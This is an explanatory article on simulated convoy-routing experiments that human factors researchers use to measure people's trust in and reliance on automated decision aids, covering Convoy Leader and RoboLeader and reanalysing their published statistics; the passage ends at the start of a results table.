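# Simulated routing tasks for studying reliance on automated decision aids

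## What a simulated routing task measures

A simulated routing task is an experiment in which a participant chooses, approves or checks a route in an artificial setting with the help of a decision aid, a computer system that suggests a route but leaves the decision to the person. The route may be for a military convoy, a truck, a private car, a ship or a robot. The experimenter makes some of the suggestions wrong. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use these tasks to find out when people follow an aid, when they should have rejected its suggestions, and how danger and a heavy workload change their behaviour.

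Outside the laboratory, people rely on automation both too much and too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definitions the field still uses, gives examples of both. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit.

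Experimenters cannot put a real ship in danger to see who notices the danger, so most studies of trust in automation use what Lee and See call a microworld, a simplified version of a real system that keeps the essential elements and leaves out the complexity that would prevent experimental control. Their examples include driving simulators for testing route-planning systems.

Routes suit a microworld because volunteers learn the task quickly, the options are few (often two), and the designer can fix the correct answer in advance. The maze task in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) is an especially clean example. A simulated aid suggests an answer and, in some versions, explains the path it took. When the suggestion is wrong, the explained path goes through a wall, so participants need no training to see the mistake. This matters because most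 participants are not specialists. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found that 20 used novices.

### One trial

In an invented but ordinary trial, the screen shows a map with a convoy at one edge, a depot at the other and two roads between them. A coloured line along the northern road marks the aid's suggestion. A panel beside the map holds short reports, and one of them, twenty minutes old, places a roadblock on the northern road. The participant can open a newer report to see whether the roadblock is still there, but this takes time. The participant then accepts the aid's suggestion or takes the southern road. The convoy either reaches the depot or meets the roadblock, which lowers the score, and then the next map appears.

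Published routing tasks differ in the choices they offer, the information they show and the way the aid gives advice. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 undergraduates each completed 150 missions, choosing which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. Lines on a tactical map showed each vehicle's route, and participants could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the aid presented its preferred vehicle as Plan A and the alternative as Plan B, so rejecting the advice always meant choosing Plan B. In Convoy Leader, the participant must deal with conflicting information from a map and an intelligence officer. In RoboLeader, the convoy is already moving and the aid proposes changes to its route.

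Whatever the setting, each trial typically records the suggestion, the correct route, the participant's choice and how long the choice took. Some programs also log what the participant looked at before choosing, which is very useful.

### What the designer sets

The first setting is reliability, the share of the aid's suggestions that are correct. The aid is often a script rather than a working route planner, so the designer can choose which suggestions will be wrong. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, a RoboLeader study, the aid was right 66% of the time. The designers of the maze task kept the aid's accuracy close to that of an unaided person, because people have good reason to follow a much better aid without checking it and to ignore a much worse one.

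Both the number and the timing of the aid's errors matter. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe earlier experiments in which participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more inclined to accept its advice without checking it. Two tasks with equally reliable aids may therefore give different results if participants see a wrong suggestion early in one and only later in the other.

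Participants also have information they can use to check the aid. Manzey and colleagues' simulation of a space capsule's life-support system involves no routes, but it illustrates the method well. When the aid diagnoses a fault, the readings needed to check the diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then remains visible for 10 seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to verify. Researchers can use the click log to distinguish participants who never looked at the readings from those who looked and followed the aid anyway, even though both give the same final answer.

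Time pressure limits how much participants can check, and it can confound a comparison if it varies along with another factor. Manzey and colleagues criticize an earlier study on these grounds. Its most highly automated aid gave participants a fixed interval in which to veto its actions and the other aid did not, so the difference in checking is hard to interpret. Feedback affects what participants can learn about the aid's reliability. Those who see the outcome of every route can estimate it after a few dozen trials, while those who see none have only their own checks to go on. Stakes may be points, money or a simulated attack on the convoy.

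Designers also add second tasks because real operators rarely have only one thing to do. Participants in the capsule simulation had to record a carbon dioxide value every 60 seconds, and those in the RoboLeader study kept in contact with command and watched their surroundings for threats. Second tasks raise workload, the demand the work places on a person.

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. Its development took three years and more than 40 laboratory, simulation and in-flight experiments, according to NASA's manual. The overall score is a weighted average of ratings on six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. According to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the three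 demand subscales concern what the task imposes on the person, and the other three concern how the person interacts with the task.

The workload questionnaire records how demanding participants found the task, which can differ from how demanding the designer meant it to be. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, dropped one study from a review because the condition intended to be harder changed neither performance nor reported workload.

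### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the aid suggests. They link the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the aid, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an aid and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on.

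Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the aid can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the aid's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. A person with poor resolution gives nearly the same trust rating to an aid that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time.

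Calibration is awkward to measure because a trust rating of five out of seven has no obvious equivalent in percent correct. One solution is to ask for percentages instead. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe a scale on which respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet particular criteria.

Trust and reliance are far too weakly correlated for a measure of one to replace a measure of the other. Patton collected studies that had measured both, using a questionnaire for trust and recorded actions for reliance (which Patton calls dependence). The weighted average correlation across studies was 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Single results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six participants.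 The studies also counted different acts as reliance, including switching a machine to automatic and agreeing with an alarm, so 0.15 should not be taken as a constant.

That correlation compares people with one another, so it does not show that trust and reliance are unaffected by changes in the aid. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also looked at experiments that deliberately varied the aid's reliability, and found that a more reliable aid raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. A researcher who inferred trust from behaviour would therefore have underestimated how much trust had changed.

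Several things pull the two measures apart:

- Workload. A busy participant may accept a route because there is no attention left to examine it, whatever they think of the aid.
- Self-confidence. Kohn and colleagues cite work proposing that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves. A skilled map reader may trust the aid and still overrule it.
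- Timing. Participants usually fill in the questionnaire after a block of trials or at the end, from memory, whereas each choice belongs to one moment and one map.
- Coarse choices. As *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out, the same yes-or-no decision can come from one person who thinks highly of the aid and another who does not.

A simulated routing task gives direct evidence of reliance, but conclusions about trust depend on a separate questionnaire, which is a weaker instrument. Some questionnaires mix questions about attitude with questions about intention.

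### Two error rates

Reliance is neither good nor bad until one knows whether the suggestion was right. Over-reliance means following the aid when the available information shows that it is wrong, or leaving it unchecked when a check would pay. Under-reliance means rejecting the aid when it is right and the person has no better information. Two rates are the usual starting point for measuring them:

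- incorrect acceptance rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ wrong suggestions given
- incorrect rejection rate = right suggestions rejected ÷ right suggestions given

The rates are useful because each has its own denominator. Suppose an aid makes 20 suggestions, 15 right and 5 wrong. Each map has two routes, so a participant who rejects a wrong suggestion takes the correct route. Two invented participants, Ana and Ben, each accept 16 suggestions.

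| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Overall acceptance | 80% | 80% |
| Incorrect acceptance rate | 20% | 100% |
| Incorrect rejection rate | 0% | 27% |
| Correct routes chosen | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Ana and Ben have the same overall acceptance rate, although Ana caught four of the five errors and Ben caught none. A high acceptance rate does not by itself show over-reliance, because it makes sense to accept most recommendations from an aid that is usually right. Real data also need separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect recommendations. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of advice on manoeuvres, participants complied with 75.3% of correct recommendations and 56.6% of incorrect ones, which suggests that they noticed some of the errors and missed many others.

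The first rate is also imprecise in this example, because with only five wrong suggestions, a single mistake changes it by 20 percentage points. A realistic aid is rarely wrong, so researchers get very few chances to observe the behaviour that interests them most.

Accepting suggestions about as often as the aid is right is called probability matching, and it is usually a mistake. For example, if an aid is right 80% of the time on maps with two routes, and participants have no way to check its suggestions, accepting every suggestion gives 80% correct routes. Accepting a random 80% of them gives only 68% (64% from accepting right suggestions and 4% from rejecting wrong ones). Accepting everything is therefore the best strategy in this task, even though it produces an incorrect acceptance rate of 100%.

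An incorrect acceptance, which human factors papers often call a commission error, counts as over-reliance only if the participant could have known better. Definitions differ on this. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view, used in 10 of their 22 studies, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another 10 studies judge reliance by whether the advice changed the participant's first answer, which 20 of the 22 studies collected before showing the advice. Under this approach, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as starting with the correct answer, receiving wrong advice and switching. If the participant's first answer already agreed with the aid, researchers cannot tell whether the participant relied on it.

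Asking participants to plan a route before they see the aid's suggestion gives clearer evidence of its influence, but it changes the task, because they have already done the work the aid was supposed to save them. If the suggestion is on the map from the start, the researcher has no first answer to compare with the final one and has to interpret the two rates in light of what the participant could see.

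### When a check is worth making

Checking takes time and effort, which people weigh against the benefit, as Raees and Papangelis note. Designers can set an explicit penalty for checking. For example, Kohn and colleagues mention a study that imposed a 30-second penalty each time participants verified the aid's advice. If the task deducts points instead, researchers can calculate whether a check is worthwhile.

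Suppose the aid is right 80% of the time, and a participant who checks chooses correctly 95% of the time. A check costs 10 points. It lowers the chance of an error from 20% to 5%, so its expected benefit is 15% of whatever an error costs:

- If an error costs 100 points, the check gains 0.15 × 100 = 15 points. This exceeds the 10 points it costs, so the check is worth making.
- If an error costs 50 points, the check gains 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 points. This is less than its cost, and the participant does better by accepting the suggestion unchecked.

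The break-even point is a loss of about 67 points per error, and it rises sharply as the aid becomes more reliable. If the aid were right 90% of the time and checking still gave 95% accuracy, an error would have to lose the participant more than 200 points for checking to be worthwhile. A participant who stops checking a very reliable aid may be behaving sensibly, even though some wrong suggestions will get through.

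Manzey and colleagues report that in two earlier studies using the capsule simulation, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of these participants had not verified the diagnosis properly, though a minority had checked everything necessary. Whether incomplete checking counts as over-reliance depends on how much time and effort checking takes and how serious the consequences of an error are.

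It also depends on what participants believe. Patton notes that people often underestimate how reliable an aid is. In the 50-point example, someone who thinks the aid is right only 60% of the time will expect a check to gain 17.5 points and keep making checks that lose points on average. From the log alone, this person looks careful. The designer has to state the reliability at the start or ask participants to estimate it in order to tell a wrong belief about the aid from a poor decision about checking.

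## Convoy Leader: when a map and an intelligence officer disagree

Convoy Leader is a computer task in which a participant chooses the safest route for a military convoy through a war-torn, hostile city. The participant has two sources of information, a map and an intelligence officer. They point to different routes, so researchers can see which one the participant follows.

### Three routes and two sources

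The map marks past locations of improvised explosive devices (IEDs, or homemade bombs) and known enemy territory. Of the three routes across the city, one has the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it. Participants have to infer from these markings that the map favours this route.

In the version best described in print, the officer appears in a video clip, spends 30 seconds describing a different route, and openly recommends it based on intelligence he obtained separately from the map. Participants can also take a third route, which neither source recommends.

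The platform came out of US Air Force research on trust between people. Lyons, Stokes and colleagues (2008), in *Trust and Decision Making*, argued that the literature concentrated on trust in automation and neglected how personnel who work in different places come to trust one another. They planned an experiment in which participants would choose a convoy route using the map, facts about each route such as the fuel it required, and information from a local expert. Each participant would hear from the expert in one of four ways:

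- a video in which the expert showed little emotion
- a video in which the expert showed strong emotion
- audio alone
- text chat

Every participant would also face low, moderate and high levels of danger. Lyons, Stokes and colleagues (2009) set out the same plan in a journal article, *Trust and decision-making*, and hoped the results would help designers of collaboration software for military command. The study was therefore mainly about the expert, with the map as part of the setting. Researchers later used the task to study automation, although its automated aid does very little.

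### More danger, less reliance on the officer

Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, ran the task with 40 participants. They created three scenarios, with low, moderate and high potential for attack along the routes, and recorded participants' choices and their stated intentions to rely on the officer or the map.

Participants followed the officer less when the danger was high, although their stated intentions did not change with the level of danger. Lyons and Stokes thought this behaviour suggested that people rely more on automation when more is at risk, and linked it to earlier findings that people tend to see automated tools as more accurate than humans.

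The evidence that participants relied less on the officer is firmer than the evidence that they relied more on the map. If the scenarios offered three routes, as the later version does, a participant who rejected the officer's route could take either the map's route or the one that neither recommended. In that case, participants could rely less on the officer without relying more on the map, and only a count of all three choices would show how much of the change went to each of the other two routes.

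A more serious difficulty comes from how the designers raised the danger. In the 2008 plan, Lyons and colleagues intended to change the number of bombs and the position of enemy forces, both of which participants see on the map. If the 2011 scenarios followed the plan, a more dangerous scenario also gave participants a different map with more evidence on it.

Suppose, for example, that the map's route passes one bomb site and the officer's passes two in the low-danger scenario, while in the high-danger scenario the numbers are five and ten. The officer's route passes twice as many bomb sites in both scenarios, but following him adds one site in the first and five in the second. A participant could sensibly follow him in the first scenario and refuse in the second without changing their opinion of officers or maps. This would also fit the lack of any difference in stated intentions, since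 participants may have reacted to an alarming route without changing their view of the officer who recommended it.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the map the same and changing what the convoy stands to lose, for example by putting more people in the trucks.

### The 2016 repeat

In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (2016), Pearson, Welk and colleagues repeated the task with 126 undergraduates at North Carolina State University, whose average age was 19. The researchers had in mind cases such as a 2002 mid-air collision in which one pilot obeyed a controller over an automated warning. They also thought the earlier experiment had little statistical power because it had only 40 participants. Since the same people met the officer in every scenario, any inconsistency in his recommendations could also have affected their trust from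 one trial to the next.

Pearson and colleagues removed that second problem by giving each student a single decision. The procedure, which ran in online survey software, went as follows:

1. The student answered ten questions about dispositional trust, meaning a general readiness to trust people. One item was "I believe in human goodness".
2. The student read the instructions, which were to find the safest route.
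3. The student saw the map first, the officer first, or both together, according to random assignment.
4. The student chose one of the three routes.
5. The student filled in questionnaires on trust in the officer, trust in the map and workload, and answered one question about how risky the situation was.

Every student faced the same scenario with the same danger, so "risk" in the results means how risky each student judged the scenario to be.

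That year, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn published *In Automation We Trust?*, a second analysis of the same 126 students. Both papers use multiple regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors is associated with an outcome while holding the others constant. The standardized coefficient, β, is the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations (SDs), when a factor rises by one SD. The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average.

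| Outcome | Factor | β in *Differences in Trust* | β in *In Automation We Trust?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the officer | Dispositional trust | .50 (p < .001) | .50 (p < .001) |
| Trust in the officer | Perceived risk | .20 (p = .009) | .23 (p = .004) |
| Trust in the map | Dispositional trust | .34 (p < .001) | .33 (p < .001) |
| Trust in the map | Workload | −.23 (p = .007) | −.25 (p = .005) |

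The coefficients differ slightly because each regression in the first paper included two factors and each in the second included three. Students who saw more risk trusted the officer more, and students who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less. In both cases the student's general disposition to trust mattered more than the situation.

The effects of risk and workload are small. Squaring a coefficient of .20 gives .04, so perceived risk accounts for roughly 4% of the variance in students' trust in the officer. In the first paper's regression, one extra point of perceived risk is associated with about one extra point of trust in the officer, on a 19-item questionnaire with totals from 19 to 95.

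*In Automation We Trust?* also splits the questionnaire about the officer into four parts from a model of trust within organizations: trust itself, and judgements of his ability, benevolence and integrity. Students who perceived more risk rated him slightly higher on all four, with coefficients between .16 and .25. That includes benevolence, which they could have learned very little about from a 30-second briefing. The pattern looks more like general warmth towards him than a judgement that his information was better.

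The workload result is based on a weak measurement. The NASA-TLX had an internal consistency of .49 in this sample, whereas the three trust questionnaires scored between .87 and .90. Internal consistency is how closely answers to a questionnaire's items rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1. Pearson and colleagues suspect that the item on physical demand lowered it, since that item makes little sense for someone using a mouse at a computer.

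It is also unclear whether higher workload lowered trust. A student who could not make out what the map showed would probably report more effort and frustration, and would also have good reason to trust the map less. In that case, the confusing map produced both ratings and workload did not affect trust. An experimenter could test whether workload lowers trust by giving half the students a second task to do while they choose.

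Another reason for doubt is that students rated the officer and the map after choosing a route. Some may have rated a source highly because they had just followed it.

Pearson and colleagues had predicted that students would rely more on the officer than on the map. More students did follow the officer, but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced it. *Differences in Trust* does not give the number of students who chose each of the three routes.

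One decision per person provides only a weak test of that prediction. Even if all 126 students had followed one source or the other, the split would have had to reach about 75 to 51 to be significant on a standard test. If any students took the third route, the comparison included fewer than 126. The study could therefore have missed a moderate preference for the officer.

### Why the two experiments seem to conflict

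Lyons and Stokes found that participants relied less on the officer when danger was high. Pearson and colleagues found that students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, and that perceived risk was unrelated to trust in the map. They describe the findings as directly contrary and offer several explanations.

Their most convincing explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. Lyons and Stokes drew their conclusion from behaviour, while the 2016 result concerns questionnaire scores. Patton's review, described above, found only a weak average correlation between trust and reliance, so it is not very surprising if one rises while the other falls. Pearson and colleagues slightly overstate the conflict when they write that the earlier participants showed more "trust" in automation, because the earlier evidence was about which route people took.

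Their second explanation is cognitive overhead, which they take from Kirlik (1993). Using an automated tool takes effort, and a busy person may decide it isn't worth it. In Convoy Leader, students would have had to judge how far to trust the map, and those who already felt stretched may have had little attention left for this. This is a reasonable explanation of the link between workload and trust in the map, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about risk, since the 2011 result was about danger, not workload.

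Pearson and colleagues also suggest that reliance showed no significant pattern because the map was not true automation. It had a clear answer but did not take over any of the work.

A difference in method may explain more than any of these. Lyons and Stokes varied the danger and observed how the same people responded, while Pearson and colleagues kept the danger constant and compared people who judged it differently. Students who rate a scenario as very risky may be more anxious, more absorbed in the story or more inclined to give high ratings, and any of these traits could go with a higher opinion of a uniformed adviser. Their ratings cannot show how a student's trust would change if the streets became more dangerous. Both results could be correct, because people who are easily alarmed may think better of the officer even if everyone follows him less when the map shows more bombs.

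The single question about risk is also ambiguous. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker distinguish situational risk, which comes from the circumstances, from relational risk, which comes from depending on a particular person or machine. They report that perceived relational risk is strongly associated with lower trust. A student asked how risky the convoy decision was could have had either kind in mind.

The 2016 results are not evidence that trust and choice are unrelated in this task, because neither paper reports whether students who trusted the officer more were more likely to take his route. Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, examined this relationship in a similar convoy task and found that trust ratings strongly predicted which adviser people followed. They varied the two advisers' pedigree, meaning how expert each was described as being. Participants trusted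 the human more, unless the automated adviser was described as far more expert.

That study gave participants an explicit reason to prefer one adviser. The 2016 students had almost no such reason, since nobody told them how often the officer or the map had been right. They may therefore have guessed or chosen a route because of small differences in layout or wording.

### Special operations personnel

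*Leading the Convoy* compares the 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces, who were 38 years old on average and taking an education programme at an Army base. Both groups used Convoy Leader. The analysis treats choosing the third route as a sign that participants relied on their own reasoning.

A larger proportion of soldiers than students took the route that nobody recommended (z = 2.5, p = .011). The z value is the difference between the two proportions divided by its expected random error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are unusual if the groups do not really differ. The researchers ran three such tests and required a p value below .0125 for each, to reduce the chance of a false alarm. The result for the unrecommended route only just met this standard. Students were somewhat more likely to follow the map (z = 1.6, p = .11), and the groups hardly differed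 in how often they followed the officer (z = 0.3, p = .7).

The soldiers also reported a lower workload than the students (means of 32.45 and 46.14) and less risk (3.14 and 4.52).

*Leading the Convoy* points to life experience and specialized training to explain why the soldiers were more independent of their advisers than the students were. But the soldiers were also twice the students' age and came from a different institution, and the sample was so small that one soldier could change the result by more than three percentage points. A comparison with older civilians, or with soldiers from units that never plan routes, would show whether the training matters.

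A soldier who took the third route acted independently, but the task cannot show whether he chose well. He may have seen something in the map that the students missed, or he may have distrusted both sources on principle.

### Which mean belongs to which measure

The published figures for the 126 students are inconsistent. Both 2016 papers report the same five pairs of numbers but label them differently, and two of those pairs also appear in the military comparison.

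| Mean (SD) | *Differences in Trust* | *In Automation We Trust?* | *Leading the Convoy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.52 (1.79) | Mean: dispositional trust. SD: perceived risk | Dispositional trust | Perceived risk |
| 3.08 (1.07) | Workload | Perceived risk | Workload, if multiplied by 15 |
| 47.81 (9.30) | Mean: perceived risk. SD: dispositional trust | Trust in the map | Not given |
| 67.44 (9.38) | Trust in the officer | Workload | Not given |
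| 31.13 (5.48) | Trust in the map | Trust in the officer | Not given |

The claim that soldiers perceived less risk depends on the first two rows. If 4.52 is the students' dispositional trust, or faith in human nature, comparing it with the soldiers' perceived risk is meaningless. If the students' perceived risk was really 3.08, it was practically identical to the soldiers' 3.14.

The regressions offer a way to check. Each one comes with an unstandardized coefficient, B, which is the change in the outcome for one point on the factor. The two kinds of coefficient have a fixed relation:

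β = B × (SD of the factor ÷ SD of the outcome)

The right labels must therefore reproduce the published β. *In Automation We Trust?* gives B = .51 and β = .50 for the effect of dispositional trust on trust in the officer.

- With that paper's own labels, the calculation is .51 × (1.79 ÷ 5.48) = .17, which is far too low.
- With the standard deviations as *Differences in Trust* assigns them, it is .51 × (9.30 ÷ 9.38) = .51, which matches apart from rounding.

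The effect of workload on trust in the map distinguishes the two sets of labels even more clearly. The published values are B = −1.26 and β = −.25. The labels in *In Automation We Trust?* produce −1.27, and the other set produces −.25. The coefficient for perceived risk happens to fit both sets equally well, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

On this evidence, *Differences in Trust* swaps its first two means but has the standard deviations in the right places. Mean perceived risk was 4.52 (SD 1.79), and mean dispositional trust was 47.81 (SD 9.30), a sensible total for ten questions scored from 1 to 7. In the military comparison, the students' mean workload of 46.14 and its standard deviation are, to within rounding, 15 times the 3.08 and 1.07 given in the other sources. Standard NASA-TLX scoring divides the weighted total by 15, so the military comparison probably printed the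 total and the other sources the average.

The difference in perceived risk between soldiers and students therefore probably stands. However, both 2016 papers describe the risk question as having a five-point scale, and the published standard deviations are too large for such a scale. The students' mean was 4.52, so their standard deviation could be at most about 1.3, even if every student answered either 1 or 5, but the published figure is 1.79. The soldiers' figure of 2.17 is also just above the maximum for their mean, which is about 2.0.

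A seven-point scale would fit both groups, so the simplest explanation is an error in describing the scale. Until someone checks the original data, it is safer to say that the soldiers probably saw less risk than to say how much less.

Smaller slips appear as well:

- *Leading the Convoy* gives the overall difference in route choice as a chi-square of .028 with two degrees of freedom. A chi-square that small would mean that the two groups chose almost identically. The number is almost certainly the p value, which corresponds to a chi-square of about 7.2.
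- The t values for risk and workload match a test that assumes the same spread in both groups, and the p values match a test that does not. Both differences are significant on either version.
- *In Automation We Trust?* states that its three factors explain 23% of the variation in trust in the map. The F statistic beside it implies about 17%, close to the 16% in the other paper.

None of these affects the direction of a finding, but anyone using a number from these papers in a meta-analysis should recalculate it first.

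### No route is the right one

Participants in Convoy Leader are supposed to find the safest route, but no published account identifies it. The map's route looks safer based on past attacks, while the officer has separate intelligence that may be newer or may be wrong. Neither 2016 paper describes what happens to the convoy after the choice. Without a correct answer, researchers cannot classify suggestions as right or wrong, so they cannot calculate the incorrect acceptance rate or the incorrect rejection rate.

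A little probability shows how much depends on what participants believe. Suppose that exactly one of the three routes is safe and that each is equally likely to be the safe one at the start. Suppose also that the two sources err independently, and that a source in error is equally likely to favour either of the two unsafe routes. If the map is right 80% of the time and the officer 60%, the three possibilities have these weights when the sources disagree:

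- the map's route is safe: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- the officer's route is safe: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- the third route is safe: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

Dividing each weight by the total of 0.24 gives its probability. The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs.

| Belief about the map | Belief about the officer | Map's route safe | Officer's route safe | Third route safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | Right 60% of the time | 67% | 25% | 8% |
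| Right 70% of the time | Right 70% of the time | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Right 60% of the time | Right 80% of the time | 25% | 67% | 8% |
| Right 30% of the time | Right 30% of the time | 32% | 32% | 37% |

A student who follows the officer may be deferring to him blindly, or may have sensibly concluded that a person on the ground knows more than a record of old bombings shows. The data look the same in both cases. The experimenters never told participants how reliable either source was, so none of the beliefs in the table is mistaken.

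The third route is the best choice only if both sources are right less than a third of the time, which is worse than chance. Mild distrust of the officer and the map is therefore a poor reason to take it. The soldiers who took it must have strongly distrusted both sources, used knowledge that this simple calculation leaves out, or chosen for some reason other than safety. An interview after the task would have been more useful here than another questionnaire.

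The map is also not a decision aid in the sense used so far, because it does not suggest a route. A participant who counts the bomb sites and picks the route with the fewest has used a display to evaluate the routes personally, but the experimenters record this as reliance on automation. If a participant tries to follow the map but miscounts, the experimenters record the choice as reliance on the officer or on private judgement.

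For the same reason, Convoy Leader is a poor test of whether people prefer humans to machines. The officer has a face, speaks and names a route, whereas the map is silent and participants have to interpret it. Participants who favour the officer may like humans, spoken advice, or being told plainly what to do.

A cleaner comparison would give both sources the same words and change only the label. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues came closer to this in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*. Participants in their X-ray screening task received simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and they often disregarded both.

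Screening tasks also have a right answer, because the item participants are looking for is either in the image or absent. So does the task in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), in which 295 people judged whether faces were authentic. With tasks like these, researchers can separate people who followed good advice from those who followed bad advice.

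Convoy Leader would need only modest changes to measure over-reliance. Researchers could draw the map's preferred route as a line, set in advance which route is safe, tell participants how often each source had been right, and give them many decisions instead of one. Giving one group only the map and another only the officer would show how people choose when the sources do not compete. As it stands, the task can show which of two conflicting sources people prefer and how that preference differs between groups such as students and soldiers, but not whether they rely too much on either source.

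## RoboLeader: approving new routes for a moving convoy

RoboLeader is a software agent that helps one person supervise a team of robots by planning their routes and passing on instructions. In the US Army Research Laboratory's routing task, the convoy is already on the road when RoboLeader proposes a detour. The participant either accepts the detour or keeps the convoy on its original route. Every proposal is right or wrong, so researchers can calculate how often participants accept wrong proposals and how often they reject right ones, which they cannot do with Convoy Leader.

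In earlier experiments, RoboLeader reduced operators' workload but did not always improve their performance, which sometimes fell when the agent did more of the work. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested whether people would catch more of RoboLeader's mistakes if it explained its recommendations. They ran two experiments, each with 60 participants recruited through the University of Central Florida. The participants' average age was 21. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, describes the same two experiments. The RoboLeader study mentioned earlier, in which the aid was right 66% of the time, reports the first experiment.

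### A thirty-minute mission

The participant supervises a crewed ground vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. The simulator is the Mixed Initiative Experimental (MIX) testbed, which researchers use to study how automation affects people who operate uncrewed vehicles. The screen shows a map, separate windows for messages from RoboLeader and from command, and four camera views.

A typical route decision goes as follows:

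1. An icon on the map marks a possible hazard on the planned route, such as a bomb, dense fog or heavy traffic.
2. Command reports whether the hazard is real or has cleared.
3. RoboLeader recommends a detour as the convoy approaches, and the participant has 15 seconds to acknowledge the message.
4. The simulation pauses until the participant accepts or rejects the detour.

While the convoy moves, participants watch the camera views and click on any enemies they see among the civilians and friendly soldiers. A message arrives about every 30 seconds, and some messages are for other units. Command also asks 18 questions per mission about what is around the convoy, why the participant chose a route and how safe the next stretch will be.

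The work keeps participants busy but does not seem to frighten them. Three fell asleep during Experiment 1 and two during Experiment 2, and the researchers excluded them.

RoboLeader recommends six detours in each mission, and two of them are wrong. Wright explains that command can have newer information than RoboLeader, which gives participants a reason to overrule it. In Experiment 1, a wrong recommendation sends the convoy around a hazard that has already cleared. The only information participants in that experiment had about each detour was the experimenters' assurance that it was at least as safe as the original route.

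This instruction gives participants less reason to reject a recommendation. If the detour is at least as safe as the original route, a participant who cares only about safety can accept every recommendation without putting the convoy at greater risk. Rejecting one makes sense only if the detour has some other drawback, such as added time, or if the participant wants to give the correct answer.

### Scoring the choices

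Each participant completes three missions and so receives 18 recommendations, 12 right and 6 wrong. This gives three scores:

- incorrect acceptances, from 0 to 6
- incorrect rejections, from 0 to 12
- correct choices, from 0 to 18, which equal 18 minus both kinds of error

A participant who accepts every proposed route makes 12 correct choices, and one who rejects every one makes 6. Twelve is a useful benchmark because a participant can reach it without reading any messages.

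Wright and colleagues use incorrect acceptances to measure complacency, which usually means paying too little attention to an automated system because it seems to be working. Unlike the click log in the space capsule simulation, this measure does not show whether participants checked anything before they chose.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. In Experiment 1, an incorrect acceptance sends the convoy on an unnecessary detour, whereas an incorrect rejection leaves it on a road with a real hazard. The total score gives both errors equal weight, although few convoy commanders would consider them equally bad.

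### Reasons and report times

The experiments apply the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them, and the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into perceiving, understanding and predicting. The SAT model matches each of these with information an agent can provide:

- Level 1: what the agent is trying to do and what is happening around it
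- Level 2: why it is doing this
- Level 3: what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is

Wright and colleagues concentrated on Level 2. They randomly assigned participants to three groups of 20, which differed in the messages they received from RoboLeader:

- **Recommendation only.** RoboLeader recommended a change of route without explanation.
- **Reason.** The message also named the hazard, as in "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED".
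- **Reason and age.** The message also stated how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the information, for example one, four or six.

Wright chose the age of the information as an example of something a designer might include but a user might not know how to use. The experimenters explained what the time meant but not how it should affect a decision.

The age of the information is closer to Level 3 than Level 2 because it affects how certain anyone can be that the hazard is still there, but participants have to work out the uncertainty themselves. The "reason and age" group therefore received a different kind of information from the "reason" group, as well as more of it, so we cannot conclude from a difference between these groups that people do worse with more explanation in general.

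### Experiment 1: the reason helps and the age does not

The table gives the average for each group.

| Measure | Recommendation only | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
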